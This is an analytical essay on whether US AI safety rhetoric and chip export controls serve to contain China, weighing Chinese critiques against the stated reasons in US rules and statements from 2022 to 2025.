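# Is AI Safety a Tool for Containing China? The Chinese Critique Weighed Against the US Record

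## What Chinese critics say and what they point to

Chinese ministries, state media and university scholars have all put forward versions of the containment reading of AI safety, the view that Western talk about the dangers of AI serves to hold back China's development. They differ in tone and in how much they concede. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of "abusing export controls to maliciously suppress China" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*). The state-run newspaper Global Times wrote that "Washington's logic is simple: China must not lead" in *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025). Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, is more careful. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong writes that the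 vocabulary of AI safety is "giving export controls a respectable name", but also calls the pursuit of AI safety "legitimate and crucial".

The two governments brought different complaints to their first official talks on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous November that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The Americans "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Chinese side took a "stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI, according to its own summary, as translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs. Beijing had already protested against American limits on the sale of advanced chips, as Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by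 China*. Both governments called the exchange constructive.

Two years passed without a second round. Some Americans complained that Beijing had sent diplomats and generalists who did not engage with the technical dangers, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author takes part in unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. The official lists suggest a smaller difference. China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator all sent representatives, and White House and State Department officials led the American team. In November 2024, the United States convened a new international network of government AI safety institutes and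 did not invite China. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart the official talks.

### Chips, safety and the word anquan

Chips came up in a conversation about risk because AI depends on them. Companies train and run models on very large numbers of specialised processors. The processing power these supply, called compute, strongly affects how capable a model can become and how many people can use it. Very few firms can make the most advanced chips, and none can do so without tools from the United States and its allies, as McGuire (2025), a former Biden administration official, told a US House committee.

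Washington can withhold chip technology from China through export controls, which are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. Before 2018 American firms could sell China a wide range of chip products and services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The later controls fall short of a complete embargo. In December 2025 Trump announced that the chip designer Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). But the controls still limit China's computing resources. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the gap in computing resources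 as almost certainly the United States' largest single advantage over China. It quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president in the cloud business of the Chinese company Tencent, who in May 2025 called the shortage of cards and computing resources "the most severe problem".

Frontier companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models and need the most compute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attracts much of the Chinese criticism because it warns of AI's dangers and also asks the US government for tighter chip controls.

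English speakers can distinguish safety from security. Safety means preventing harm in general, as in aviation, while security implies an adversary, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains. The distinction is less clear in AI. The International AI Safety Report, a survey by more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including a possible loss of human control) and systemic effects such as those on jobs, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The report thus treats malicious use as a safety problem even though it involves an attacker. Misuse was also the issue the American delegation raised in Geneva.

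Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". CSET's translation of *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, a Chinese technical standard, mostly uses "safety" in the text, even though the standard's own English title says "security". In August 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, published an article in English about "AI safety and security". The Chinese translation, Xiao (2026), *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, uses only *anquan* for that phrase. The difference also affects what people think AI safety covers. Geopolitechs reports that in the unofficial meetings, the Chinese side tends to understand it as a set of present problems, including US chip restrictions, model registration with regulators and content rules. Americans mostly want to discuss catastrophic risks and loss of control.

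### Ministries and state media

Chinese ministries criticise the stretching of national security, not AI safety itself. The pattern goes back at least to October 2023, when China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). It opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", along with "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It also warns of AI's "unpredictable risks" and asks developers to ensure that AI always stays under human control. Xi Jinping repeated both points in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to the ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he said countries should keep AI "always under human control" and jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI".

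Guo's remarks of January 2025 responded to a new US rule that sorted countries into tiers of access to AI technology. Guo said the rule's "real purpose" was to deny China and other developing countries the chance to advance by their own efforts. To support this claim about motive, Guo offered only the rule's design and the objections of American technology companies. In July 2026, US officials were threatening sanctions over distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other model's abilities. Like Guo, China's Ministry of Commerce cited American businesses in its response, *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*. The ministry called the threats "AI hegemonism", said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and pointed to nearly 200 US start-ups that wanted to keep their access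 to Chinese open-source models.

State media go further and attack the warnings themselves, which in 2025 were warnings about China. The Global Times article of March 2025 appeared after Washington added 80 companies, more than 50 of them based in China, to its export control list and US intelligence agencies reported, in the same week, that China aimed to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. Global Times described this as an old routine in which any Chinese breakthrough is labelled a threat and then met with suppression. Three weeks earlier, in Global Times' *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (2025), Ding Gang, a senior editor at the People's Daily, had drawn a parallel with CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from socialist countries, including China. Neither article mentions accidents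 or loss of control. Both also hold that embargoes fail, which is in tension with the foreign ministry's complaint that they deprive China of development.

By mid-2026 Chinese critics had shifted their focus to AI safety itself and to Anthropic. On 14 May, while Trump was visiting Beijing, Anthropic published a policy paper that described two possible worlds in 2028. It preferred the one in which the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and recommended tighter chip controls, action against distillation and the promotion of American AI abroad to achieve this. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) described these recommendations as advice on "how to contain China's AI sector" and attributed them to commercial fear, since Anthropic's models cost dozens of times as much to use as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

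In June Anthropic published a second document, about slowing AI down. Chen (2026) responded in the Chinese-language edition of the Global Times with *AI巨头喊“刹车”,小心被算计* (roughly, "AI giants shout 'brake': beware of their schemes"), which compares the proposal with carbon quotas. Chen argues that rich countries industrialised first, then capped emissions in the name of humanity and made latecomers pay to develop. Ceilings on model capability, compute thresholds and compliance reviews would likewise freeze the gap in AI, Chen says, and force latecomers to buy the leaders' products at high prices. Chen grants that discussion of governance and safety has real value, but dismisses as absurd the fear that AI threatens human survival. A month later Xi insisted on human control of AI, which suggests that the leadership takes at least some worries of this kind seriously.

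Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, often signals official thinking. In a post on 30 August 2026, it accused the United States of turning its own "safety boundaries" into "the default rules for the entire world", according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It also demanded proof that American companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, and asked both sides to jointly draw the line between real security threats and "mere technological competition". The account is asking for more oversight of AI, provided that Washington does not write the terms alone.

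### The scholars

University writers concede more than the newspapers do. *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao, April 2026) describes a shift in Washington from AI safety, understood as ethical risks and algorithmic harms, towards strategic competition. Xiao writes that safety is still discussed, but the discussion is "increasingly fused with national security considerations", and frontier companies become gatekeepers who decide which countries get advanced AI. A month later, on the eve of Trump's visit, Xiao stressed in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that experts on both sides share many of the same worries and that not every question should be seen in terms of "technological containment". The August article also criticises Beijing for having set out no clear public agenda for the renewed talks.

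Dong's criticism is about who defines the danger. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) observes that American talk of existential risk from frontier models casts US companies "as both sources of danger and essential partners in control". Dong treats China's own slogan, that AI safety is a global public good, as a competing narrative of the same sort. Dong's 2026 article discusses Anthropic's decision that April to withhold its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities and to give selected institutions access. Dong writes that the selection followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, about 150 organisations in 15 countries had joined the programme by July, none of them Chinese. Dong also accepts that a Chinese safety pledge without outside verification offers Washington "scant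 reassurance", and wants independent tests whose results neither side has to take on trust.

In the unofficial meetings, some Chinese experts also ask why the United States, which has no federal AI law, should lead the conversation on AI safety, and why it races ahead if it is so worried. Others think Washington tends to seek negotiated limits when its technological lead is small and to rely on pressure when the lead is large. Geopolitechs reports these views alongside the American reply that state laws and consumer protection rules already apply to AI, and that a catastrophe in one country would also harm the other.

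### The Fudan argument

Yao Xu and four colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai made the most detailed case against Anthropic in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The paper responds to *When AI Builds Itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June 2026. In that report, Anthropic warned that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years, and argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Such a pause would require laboratories in several countries to stop together and be able to verify that the others had stopped.

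The Fudan paper treats Anthropic's safety message as a brand built over years. It cites the company's regular reports on criminal misuse of Claude, its handling of Mythos, and the research institute it founded in March 2026. According to the paper, all three convey that the dangers are close and that Anthropic can deal with them.

The critics also argue that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic sell shares, as do the report's own figures. The company filed confidentially for a public listing on 1 June, three days before the report came out and about a week after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic disclosed that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, a figure that may appeal to investors even if it alarms regulators. On 9 June the company released two new models. The critics also point out that Dario Amodei, its chief executive,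 never signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause.

Their last charge concerns Anthropic's national security work. The company built special Claude models for US security agencies in June 2025 and won a Defense Department contract in July. It kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. These bans "primarily protect the U.S. domestic public", they write, and leave foreign military and intelligence work open. They cite a Financial Times report that six Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations.

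The charge fits the surveillance limit, which names Americans, better than the weapons limit, which has no such restriction in the paper's wording. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), a companion paper from two days earlier, gives the charge firmer support. It quotes a policy essay in which Amodei proposes to ban the "domestic use" of fully autonomous weapons, then asks why a principle of human safety should stop at the US border.

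The argument from timing is weaker, since a company can profit from saying what it believes. The authors partly concede this. They ask only "whether the core motivation centers entirely on safety", and the companion paper allows that safety claims and commercial interests "can reinforce each other". They also do not describe the pause as a plot against China, and they note that both Chinese and American laboratories would have to take part. Their practical objections are that nobody can yet verify a halt and that too many developers would stay outside it. Much of their supporting material is American, including OpenAI head Sam Altman's remark that Anthropic practises "fear-based marketing".

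A third paper, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), also takes up the Geneva dispute. It calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in any dialogue on AI.

### The evidence the critics cite

The critics point to four kinds of evidence. First, US officials cite the dangers of AI when they restrict chip sales to China. Second, frontier companies that warn of catastrophe, especially Anthropic, press the US government to tighten those restrictions. Third, some people in the safety community (the researchers, funders, advocates and company staff whose stated main concern is severe harm from advanced AI) believe the outcome will be safe only if the United States or its allies develop advanced AI before China does. The Fudan scholars cite Amodei's call for a coalition of democracies that would secure the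 lead. Fourth, the US government has shifted from talking about safety to talking about security and competition, as Xiao describes. In June 2025, for example, it renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

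## Three versions of the claim and how to test them

A critic who calls AI safety a tool of containment may be accusing Americans of lying about the danger, of exploiting a real worry, or only of doing harm, whatever their motives. Each charge needs different evidence, and critics do not always say which one they mean.

The pretext claim is that people who cite safety do not believe in the danger and use it to hide a wish to hold China back. For example, a trade official might privately think talk of AI catastrophe is nonsense but cite it to ban the sale of a chip to China. Smugglers might then evade the ban so easily that Chinese companies lose nothing and Beijing barely notices. The official would still have used a pretext, even though there was no sincere concern for anyone to exploit and the ban neither slowed China nor soured relations.

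The co-optation claim is that the concern about safety is sincere, but governments or companies have used it to gain a competitive advantage. In a hypothetical case, researchers fear that AI models will help terrorists make pathogens, so they propose a bill requiring a safety test for every model sold in their country. Ministers and domestic companies share the fear, but the companies also want fewer rivals, and they persuade the ministers to limit the bill to Chinese models. The bill then fails in committee. Nobody lied about the danger and China lost nothing, but the companies still changed a safety proposal to serve their own interests.

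The effect claim is that policies defended as safety hold China back and damage trust, whatever anyone intends. For example, after a serious accident with an AI system, a government might stop all exports of a chip, to allies as well as rivals, and put equally strict limits on its own companies. Even if no official wanted an advantage over China and no company gained one, Chinese laboratories could lose two years because they had no other supplier, and Chinese experts could stop coming to joint meetings on AI risk.

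Many people shape a policy, so more than one of the claims can be true of it. An insincere official and a sincere researcher may have worked on the same rule. The pretext claim therefore has to be about particular people, and evidence that one of them was insincere does not show that the others were.

The effect claim is the easiest to support. Xiao writes that tighter controls constrain China's traditional ways of acquiring advanced technology while speeding up its efforts to innovate at home. On trust, the writer Zilan Qian has argued that Americans harm the cause of AI safety in China when they call export controls "AI safety." *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to Qian, recounts her anecdotes of American researchers who assumed that Chinese colleagues would support their work on the controls. The reply accepts that this was foolish but defends the controls as a way to keep powerful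 AI in fewer hands. It also points out that some cooperation on company safety frameworks succeeded while the controls were in force.

A bad motive does not make a safety claim false. The trade official in the first example may be wrong to think the danger is nonsense. People with no interest in containing China also describe such dangers. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles three of the Chinese scientists most vocal about safety, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, two of whom led state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. People who are sincerely afraid can also be mistaken about the danger or the remedy.

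### The argument premise by premise

The critics infer American motives from American behaviour. Written out, the argument runs:

1. US policy joins AI safety to competition with China.
2. If safety were the real aim, US policy would not join them.
3. So safety is an instrument of competition.

The first premise has plenty of support, though not everywhere. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which words appear near each other in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, which included Joe Biden's executive order on AI, "safety" was most closely tied to "robustness" and "reliability". In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was most closely tied to "stability". At least some American policy thus treated safety as an engineering matter. But word associations are weak evidence of motives, and a collection of export rules would probably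 show different ones.

Competition with China can also serve as an argument against safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what large AI companies told the US government when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Google, for example, said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition." The paper argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, the case against meaningful regulation becomes nearly irresistible. Companies and officials here link safety to competition, as the first premise requires, but they use the rivalry as a tool to weaken safety rules.

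The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which critics rarely defend. It is a prediction about how sincere people would behave if they had a powerful rival, and there is a good historical counterexample. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed early methods of risk analysis for nuclear technology during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He suggested that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. American engineers were still trying to prevent accidents even while their country was competing hard.

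Starr's story comes from *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. They tell it for a different purpose. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have emptied established engineering terms such as "safety case" of their meaning, and use talk of an arms race to speed up military adoption of AI that falls below the old safety standards. They think this could leave the United States weaker against China. It is therefore possible to believe that Americans have co-opted AI safety without believing that China is the victim.

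### Why sincere people might join safety to competition

AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military applications. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. According to the think tank CEPA, the White House reportedly put export controls on two Anthropic models for this reason in 2026, then abruptly lifted them. Officials who feared criminal hackers and officials who feared a foreign army could both have supported those controls. *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, points out that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, which makes arms control difficult because states do not want to give up the valuable civilian uses. A country subject to a restriction loses those civilian uses as well as the military ones.

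Dual use explains why safety and military security overlap, but not an interest in market share. Someone worried only about AI-assisted hacking has no obvious reason to care whose models sell best abroad.

Even purely defensive policies can look hostile. In the best-known treatment of this problem, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy large enough for that could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure", but Jervis remarks that the problem was the consequences of British policy, not British wishes.

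*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) adapts the security dilemma to technology. In the classic dilemma, a state arms itself because it sees its neighbour arming. In Kot's version, a state sees its neighbour acquiring technology that might have military uses, and it can respond by cutting off supplies because the two economies depend on each other. Scholars disagree on whether this is defensive, because it protects the state's own technology, or offensive, because it damages the other side's industry.

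This explanation assumes that both governments mainly want to be secure, which is part of what the critics dispute. Kot also reviews a rival account, in which a dominant power cuts off technology to stay dominant. If that is right, holding China back is the aim and not a side effect. Kot prefers the security dilemma partly because it is more useful to policymakers, but that doesn't show that it describes Washington correctly.

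Securitization theory starts from what officials say. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others in the Copenhagen School developed it in the 1990s. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes how a person with authority declares that something valuable, such as the state, faces a threat to its existence. If the relevant audience agrees, the government can take emergency measures outside the normal rules. For example, governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and years of war, but have not done the same with traffic deaths, which are more numerous.

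The definition applies whether or not the speaker is sincere, and the theory is most useful for showing how co-optation could happen without anyone lying. Safety researchers usually say that AI endangers humanity, which is a reason to work with China. A government that takes up the warning may say that AI endangers the nation, which sounds like the same threat but is a reason to work against China. Kot also cites scholars who have noticed that a government that declares a rival's civilian technology a threat may win support at home and provoke the rival into doing the same.

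In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere and self-interested groups come to support the same rule. Baptists backed laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, backed them because the laws shut their competitors for a day. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, concluded that a well-designed rule can protect an industry from competition while the public believes it serves only the common good.

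The chip controls have a coalition of this kind. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* lists safety researchers who fear catastrophe, China hawks who regard China as an enemy, and protectionists who want to shield American business. Its author supports the controls for both safety and human rights reasons, so the groups overlap. A later paper, *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), adds that the winning moral argument can change dramatically from one US administration to the next. If officials keep a restriction but replace its justification, the restriction probably didn't depend on the original justification.

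Yandle's theory fits the co-optation claim better than the pretext claim, because the Baptists are sincere. It also leaves open whether the rule is good, since bootleggers can profit from a ban on alcohol whether or not alcohol is harmful.

### How much the combination proves

A short calculation shows how little the mere combination of safety and competition can establish. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose there are only two possibilities, pretext and sincere concern about a dual-use technology, and that a reader starts out giving pretext a probability of 0.30. If the officials are using a pretext, they will almost certainly mix safety with competition, say with probability 0.95. If they are sincere they will still probably do so, for the reasons above, say with probability 0.80. Bayes' rule gives the probability of pretext once the reader has seen the mixture:

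(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 0.34

The observation should raise the reader's probability of pretext from 0.30 to about 0.34. The critics' second premise implies that the 0.80 figure should be close to zero. At 0.05, the same observation would raise the probability to 0.89. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how sincere officials would behave.

Ten independent observations of this strength would raise the reader's probability of pretext to about 0.70, but ten speeches defending one policy are not independent, so they would raise it less. A single observation three times as likely under pretext as under sincerity would raise it from 0.30 to 0.56. One would also expect the mixture under co-optation, so it cannot distinguish co-optation from pretext either.

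### Five tests that separate the claims better

Better evidence comes from situations in which a sincere person and an insincere one would act differently.

One such situation is the regulation of American companies. If advanced models are dangerous whoever builds them, safety rules should also apply to American companies, whereas someone using safety as a pretext would want rules only for foreigners. The test works best for accidents and loss of control, which could begin in any laboratory. It works less well for military misuse, because a government can sincerely trust its own army more than a rival's. Some rules that bind American companies also prove little about motive. Lawfare describes controls on models that shut out some of the American laboratories' own engineers because they are not US citizens. These controls burden the companies, but they restrict people by nationality rather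 than by how safely they work. Statements by the companies and CAISI about safety rules for American models are better evidence.

One test is whether those making the safety argument stick to it when it would lose the United States an advantage. Scholars of international relations look for costly signals, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines as statements or actions whose sender would suffer a loss for failing to follow through. These include public promises and commitments that impose a continuing burden, such as accounting for the chips in data centres. Safety arguments for restricting only China require little sacrifice from the United States, so a proposal to slow American companies as well, like the one made in September 2026, is better evidence of motive.

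The sacrifice has to be large, however. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive government might make heavy sacrifices now if it expected such AI to give it enough power, then break its word once it had the technology. Even a government that is sincere today may change its mind or lose an election. A government that refuses to make the sacrifice may still be sincere, because, as *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* notes, a state seeking only security must often make itself more vulnerable to prove it. Passing this test is therefore stronger evidence of sincerity than failing it is of pretext.

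The timing of warnings about AI can also help test these claims. People who warned about AI before China was a serious competitor did not invent the concern to contain China. This is good evidence against the pretext claim for those people, including members of the safety community who now want the United States to win the race. It is not evidence against co-optation, which requires a sincere concern to exist first. Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, a discussion of a history of export controls, describes how Washington limited trade in scientific and technological knowledge to secure a lead over the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Washington could therefore have attached existing concerns about AI safety to a policy of staying ahead of rivals that predates them.

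Another test is whether Washington would loosen the restrictions in exchange for safety measures that outsiders can verify. It should be willing to if the restrictions exist because Chinese AI might be unsafe, but it has no reason to offer if it wants to hold China back. The absence of an offer is weaker evidence while nobody can check compliance, and a sincere negotiator might keep the restrictions as leverage until a deal is ready. But an explicit refusal to trade them for verified safety would be hard to explain on safety grounds alone. Washington has the chance to make such an offer because it has chip controls it could loosen and official talks have resumed.

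The last test compares the scope of a restriction with the risk used to justify it. A rule against AI-designed weapons that also stops a hospital from buying ordinary computers goes beyond its stated purpose. Writing for the Asia Society, Triolo argues that US technology controls were originally described as a "small yard, high fence", with strict rules for only a few critical technologies, but now cover large parts of the chip and advanced computing industries.

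A broad rule is ambiguous evidence of motive, because a government that cannot tell civilian buyers from military ones may write one in good faith. Kot argues that this happened with China as the state drew private companies and the armed forces closer together, but warns that the argument rests on a single case. It is fairer to compare the rule with narrower ones that would reduce the same risk. For example, *Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposes banning chip sales to China altogether but letting Chinese companies rent computing power over the internet, with monitoring for dangerous uses. The author expects Beijing to find this condescending, but thinks it would allow more Chinese development than the existing controls while others kept possession of the chips. If officials reject a workable alternative of this kind, their reasons are better evidence of motive than the breadth of the original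 rule.

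## Safety reasons given for the chip export controls

The chip controls are a good case for these tests because American officials have publicly explained the controls several times. Between 2022 and 2025 they discussed five subjects: China's military, human rights abuses, misuse of AI by third parties such as terrorists, accidents and loss of control, and America's technological lead. The safety community worries mostly about misuse by third parties, accidents and loss of control. If officials used AI safety as a cover story for the controls, those worries should appear early and often in what they wrote.

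### The first controls, 2022

In September 2022, three weeks before the first broad controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced processors and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

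Most of Sullivan's speech was about speeding up American technological progress through $52 billion for chipmaking, more research funding and easier immigration for scientists. He presented export controls as a way to slow others down. Sullivan pointed to that year's restrictions on Russia, which had forced the Russian military to use chips from dishwashers, and concluded that such controls could be "a new strategic asset" for penalizing adversaries. He described AI as a source of economic growth and military power, and spent half a sentence on stopping competitors from using American technology against "their own people". The speech did not mention accidents, loss of control or terrorists.

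In an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Lamb (2022) discussed Sullivan's speech alongside the new US National Security Strategy, which Lamb accused of a "Cold War mentality". The speech supports part of the containment reading, because a country can also widen its lead by slowing its rival. But it is poor evidence for the claim that safety is a pretext, because Sullivan stated the competitive aim openly and offered no safety reason that could have hidden it.

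The Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the Commerce Department's export rules, issued the controls on 7 October. Companies needed a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips, computers containing those chips, or certain chipmaking tools. The Bureau said it would refuse most applications for the chips. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even with equipment from other countries.

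The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives military modernisation and human rights as the two main reasons for the controls. Officials wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that the Chinese state was using AI surveillance tools to track its citizens. The harms described in the rule's background section come from deliberate uses of AI. The section does not mention accidents, loss of control or weapons in the hands of terrorists.

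Two passages support the critics. In the first, officials acknowledged that the restricted tools also produce chips for communications, health care and transport. They justified the rule's breadth by China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian research and the armed forces and so makes it hard to know where a chip will end up. In the second, they wrote that China's ability to make such advanced chips at home would in itself be against American interests, which is an objection to the industry as well as to its military customers. The law firm ArentFox Schiff read the rule the same way. Its *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) told clients that the rule would probably damage China's chip and supercomputer industries, and that this was "clearly the point".

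### Frontier models enter the rules, 2023

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls and began to write about frontier models. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) called large dual-use models "particularly problematic" because they could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. It listed combat drones, target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks among the possible uses.

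Safety researchers also use much of this vocabulary, but Bureau officials wrote that the danger came from the Chinese armed forces, whose goal was to surpass those of the United States and its allies. They did not discuss models that misbehave or help amateurs make pathogens.

The Bureau scores chips by total processing performance, which combines how many calculations a chip can do per second with how precise they are. Chips scoring 4,800 or more fell under the strictest control. If the score were the only limit, a buyer who could not get one chip scoring 4,800 could buy three scoring 1,600 and link them together. To prevent this, the Bureau added a second measure, performance density, which relates the score to the chip's size. A data-centre chip scoring only 1,600 now came under the strictest control if its density was 5.92 or higher. Somewhat weaker chips went into a lower tier, where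 the exporter could notify the Bureau in advance instead of applying for a licence.

These limits track how useful a chip is for training large AI models. They cannot distinguish a military model from a medical one, so the rule restricted training in general to prevent military use. The Bureau tried to limit the damage by exempting chips scoring below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. After complaints that the first rule would deter American universities from working with Chinese researchers, it also confirmed that the restrictions on Americans' activities did not cover published and fundamental research.

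In the 2023 text, officials cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science and manufacturing. They used this partly as a reason for restraint, since that lead could weaken if the controls made American companies lose too many customers. One member of Congress had passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. The Bureau replied that it shared the concern and meant the controls to be as focused as possible.

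### The 2024 memorandum

The fullest discussion of AI safety appeared in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, issued in October 2024, which mainly concerned how the US government itself should promote and use AI. In it, Biden warned that AI could cause harm "even without malicious intent" if it lacked sufficient protections. The memorandum directed the US AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to check whether a model could help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons. They were also to check whether it could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other models able to do so, which is close to what safety researchers mean by loss of control.

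Even here, most of the roughly five-page subsection on risks covers cyber, nuclear, chemical and biological threats and which agency should test for them. Accidents and autonomous behaviour get only a few phrases, and these apply to American models, which are the ones the institute was to test.

The memorandum also ties safety to the American lead in AI more closely than any of the export rules do. The White House argues that American technological leadership lets "like-minded entities" work together to reduce the risks of misuse and accidents, and that losing the lead would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide". This is an official version of the race-to-win argument, the claim that the United States or its allies must reach advanced AI first for the outcome to be safe. Critics can cite the memorandum, unlike the 2022 texts, as evidence of an American president presenting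 technological dominance as a condition of safety. The timing is a problem for them, though, because the controls had by then been in force for two years on other grounds.

### The Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau issued the rule that Guo Jiakun criticised the next day. The rule extended licensing requirements for advanced chips to most of the world and placed new controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying to train it.

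Eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips freely. Most other countries got a quota of about 50,000 advanced chips, which a government could double by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. Companies from these countries could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years if they met security standards, and orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards any limit. For China and other countries under a US arms embargo, the Bureau still presumed it would refuse a licence, whatever the quantity.

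The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) now gave misuse by third parties a prominent place. It relied on a US intelligence community assessment that named four dangers: advanced military and intelligence uses, weapons of mass destruction made by non-experts, powerful cyberattacks, and human rights violations such as mass surveillance. It explained that a model trained on chemical or biological data could supply laboratory protocols and help with troubleshooting, so that people without special training could make a weapon cheaply. The safety community had been making the same argument, which applies whatever the weapon maker's nationality.

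Officials also defended the rule as a way to keep the American lead in AI. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails" and praised the rule for "keeping frontier training at home". Sullivan spoke of a national security responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Neither announcement mentions accidents or loss of control, and neither does the intelligence assessment's list of dangers.

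Some parts of the rule fit the stated fear of misuse. The controls on model weights covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, and the Bureau required secure storage for them abroad, which makes them harder for terrorists, criminals or a foreign army to steal. Other parts fit the goal of preserving the American lead better. American companies with the most trusted status had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States, and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside a group of close allies. If terrorism were the only concern, how well a data centre is guarded would matter much more than which country receives the investment. Location does matter for safety in one respect, since a government can seize a data centre on its own soil.

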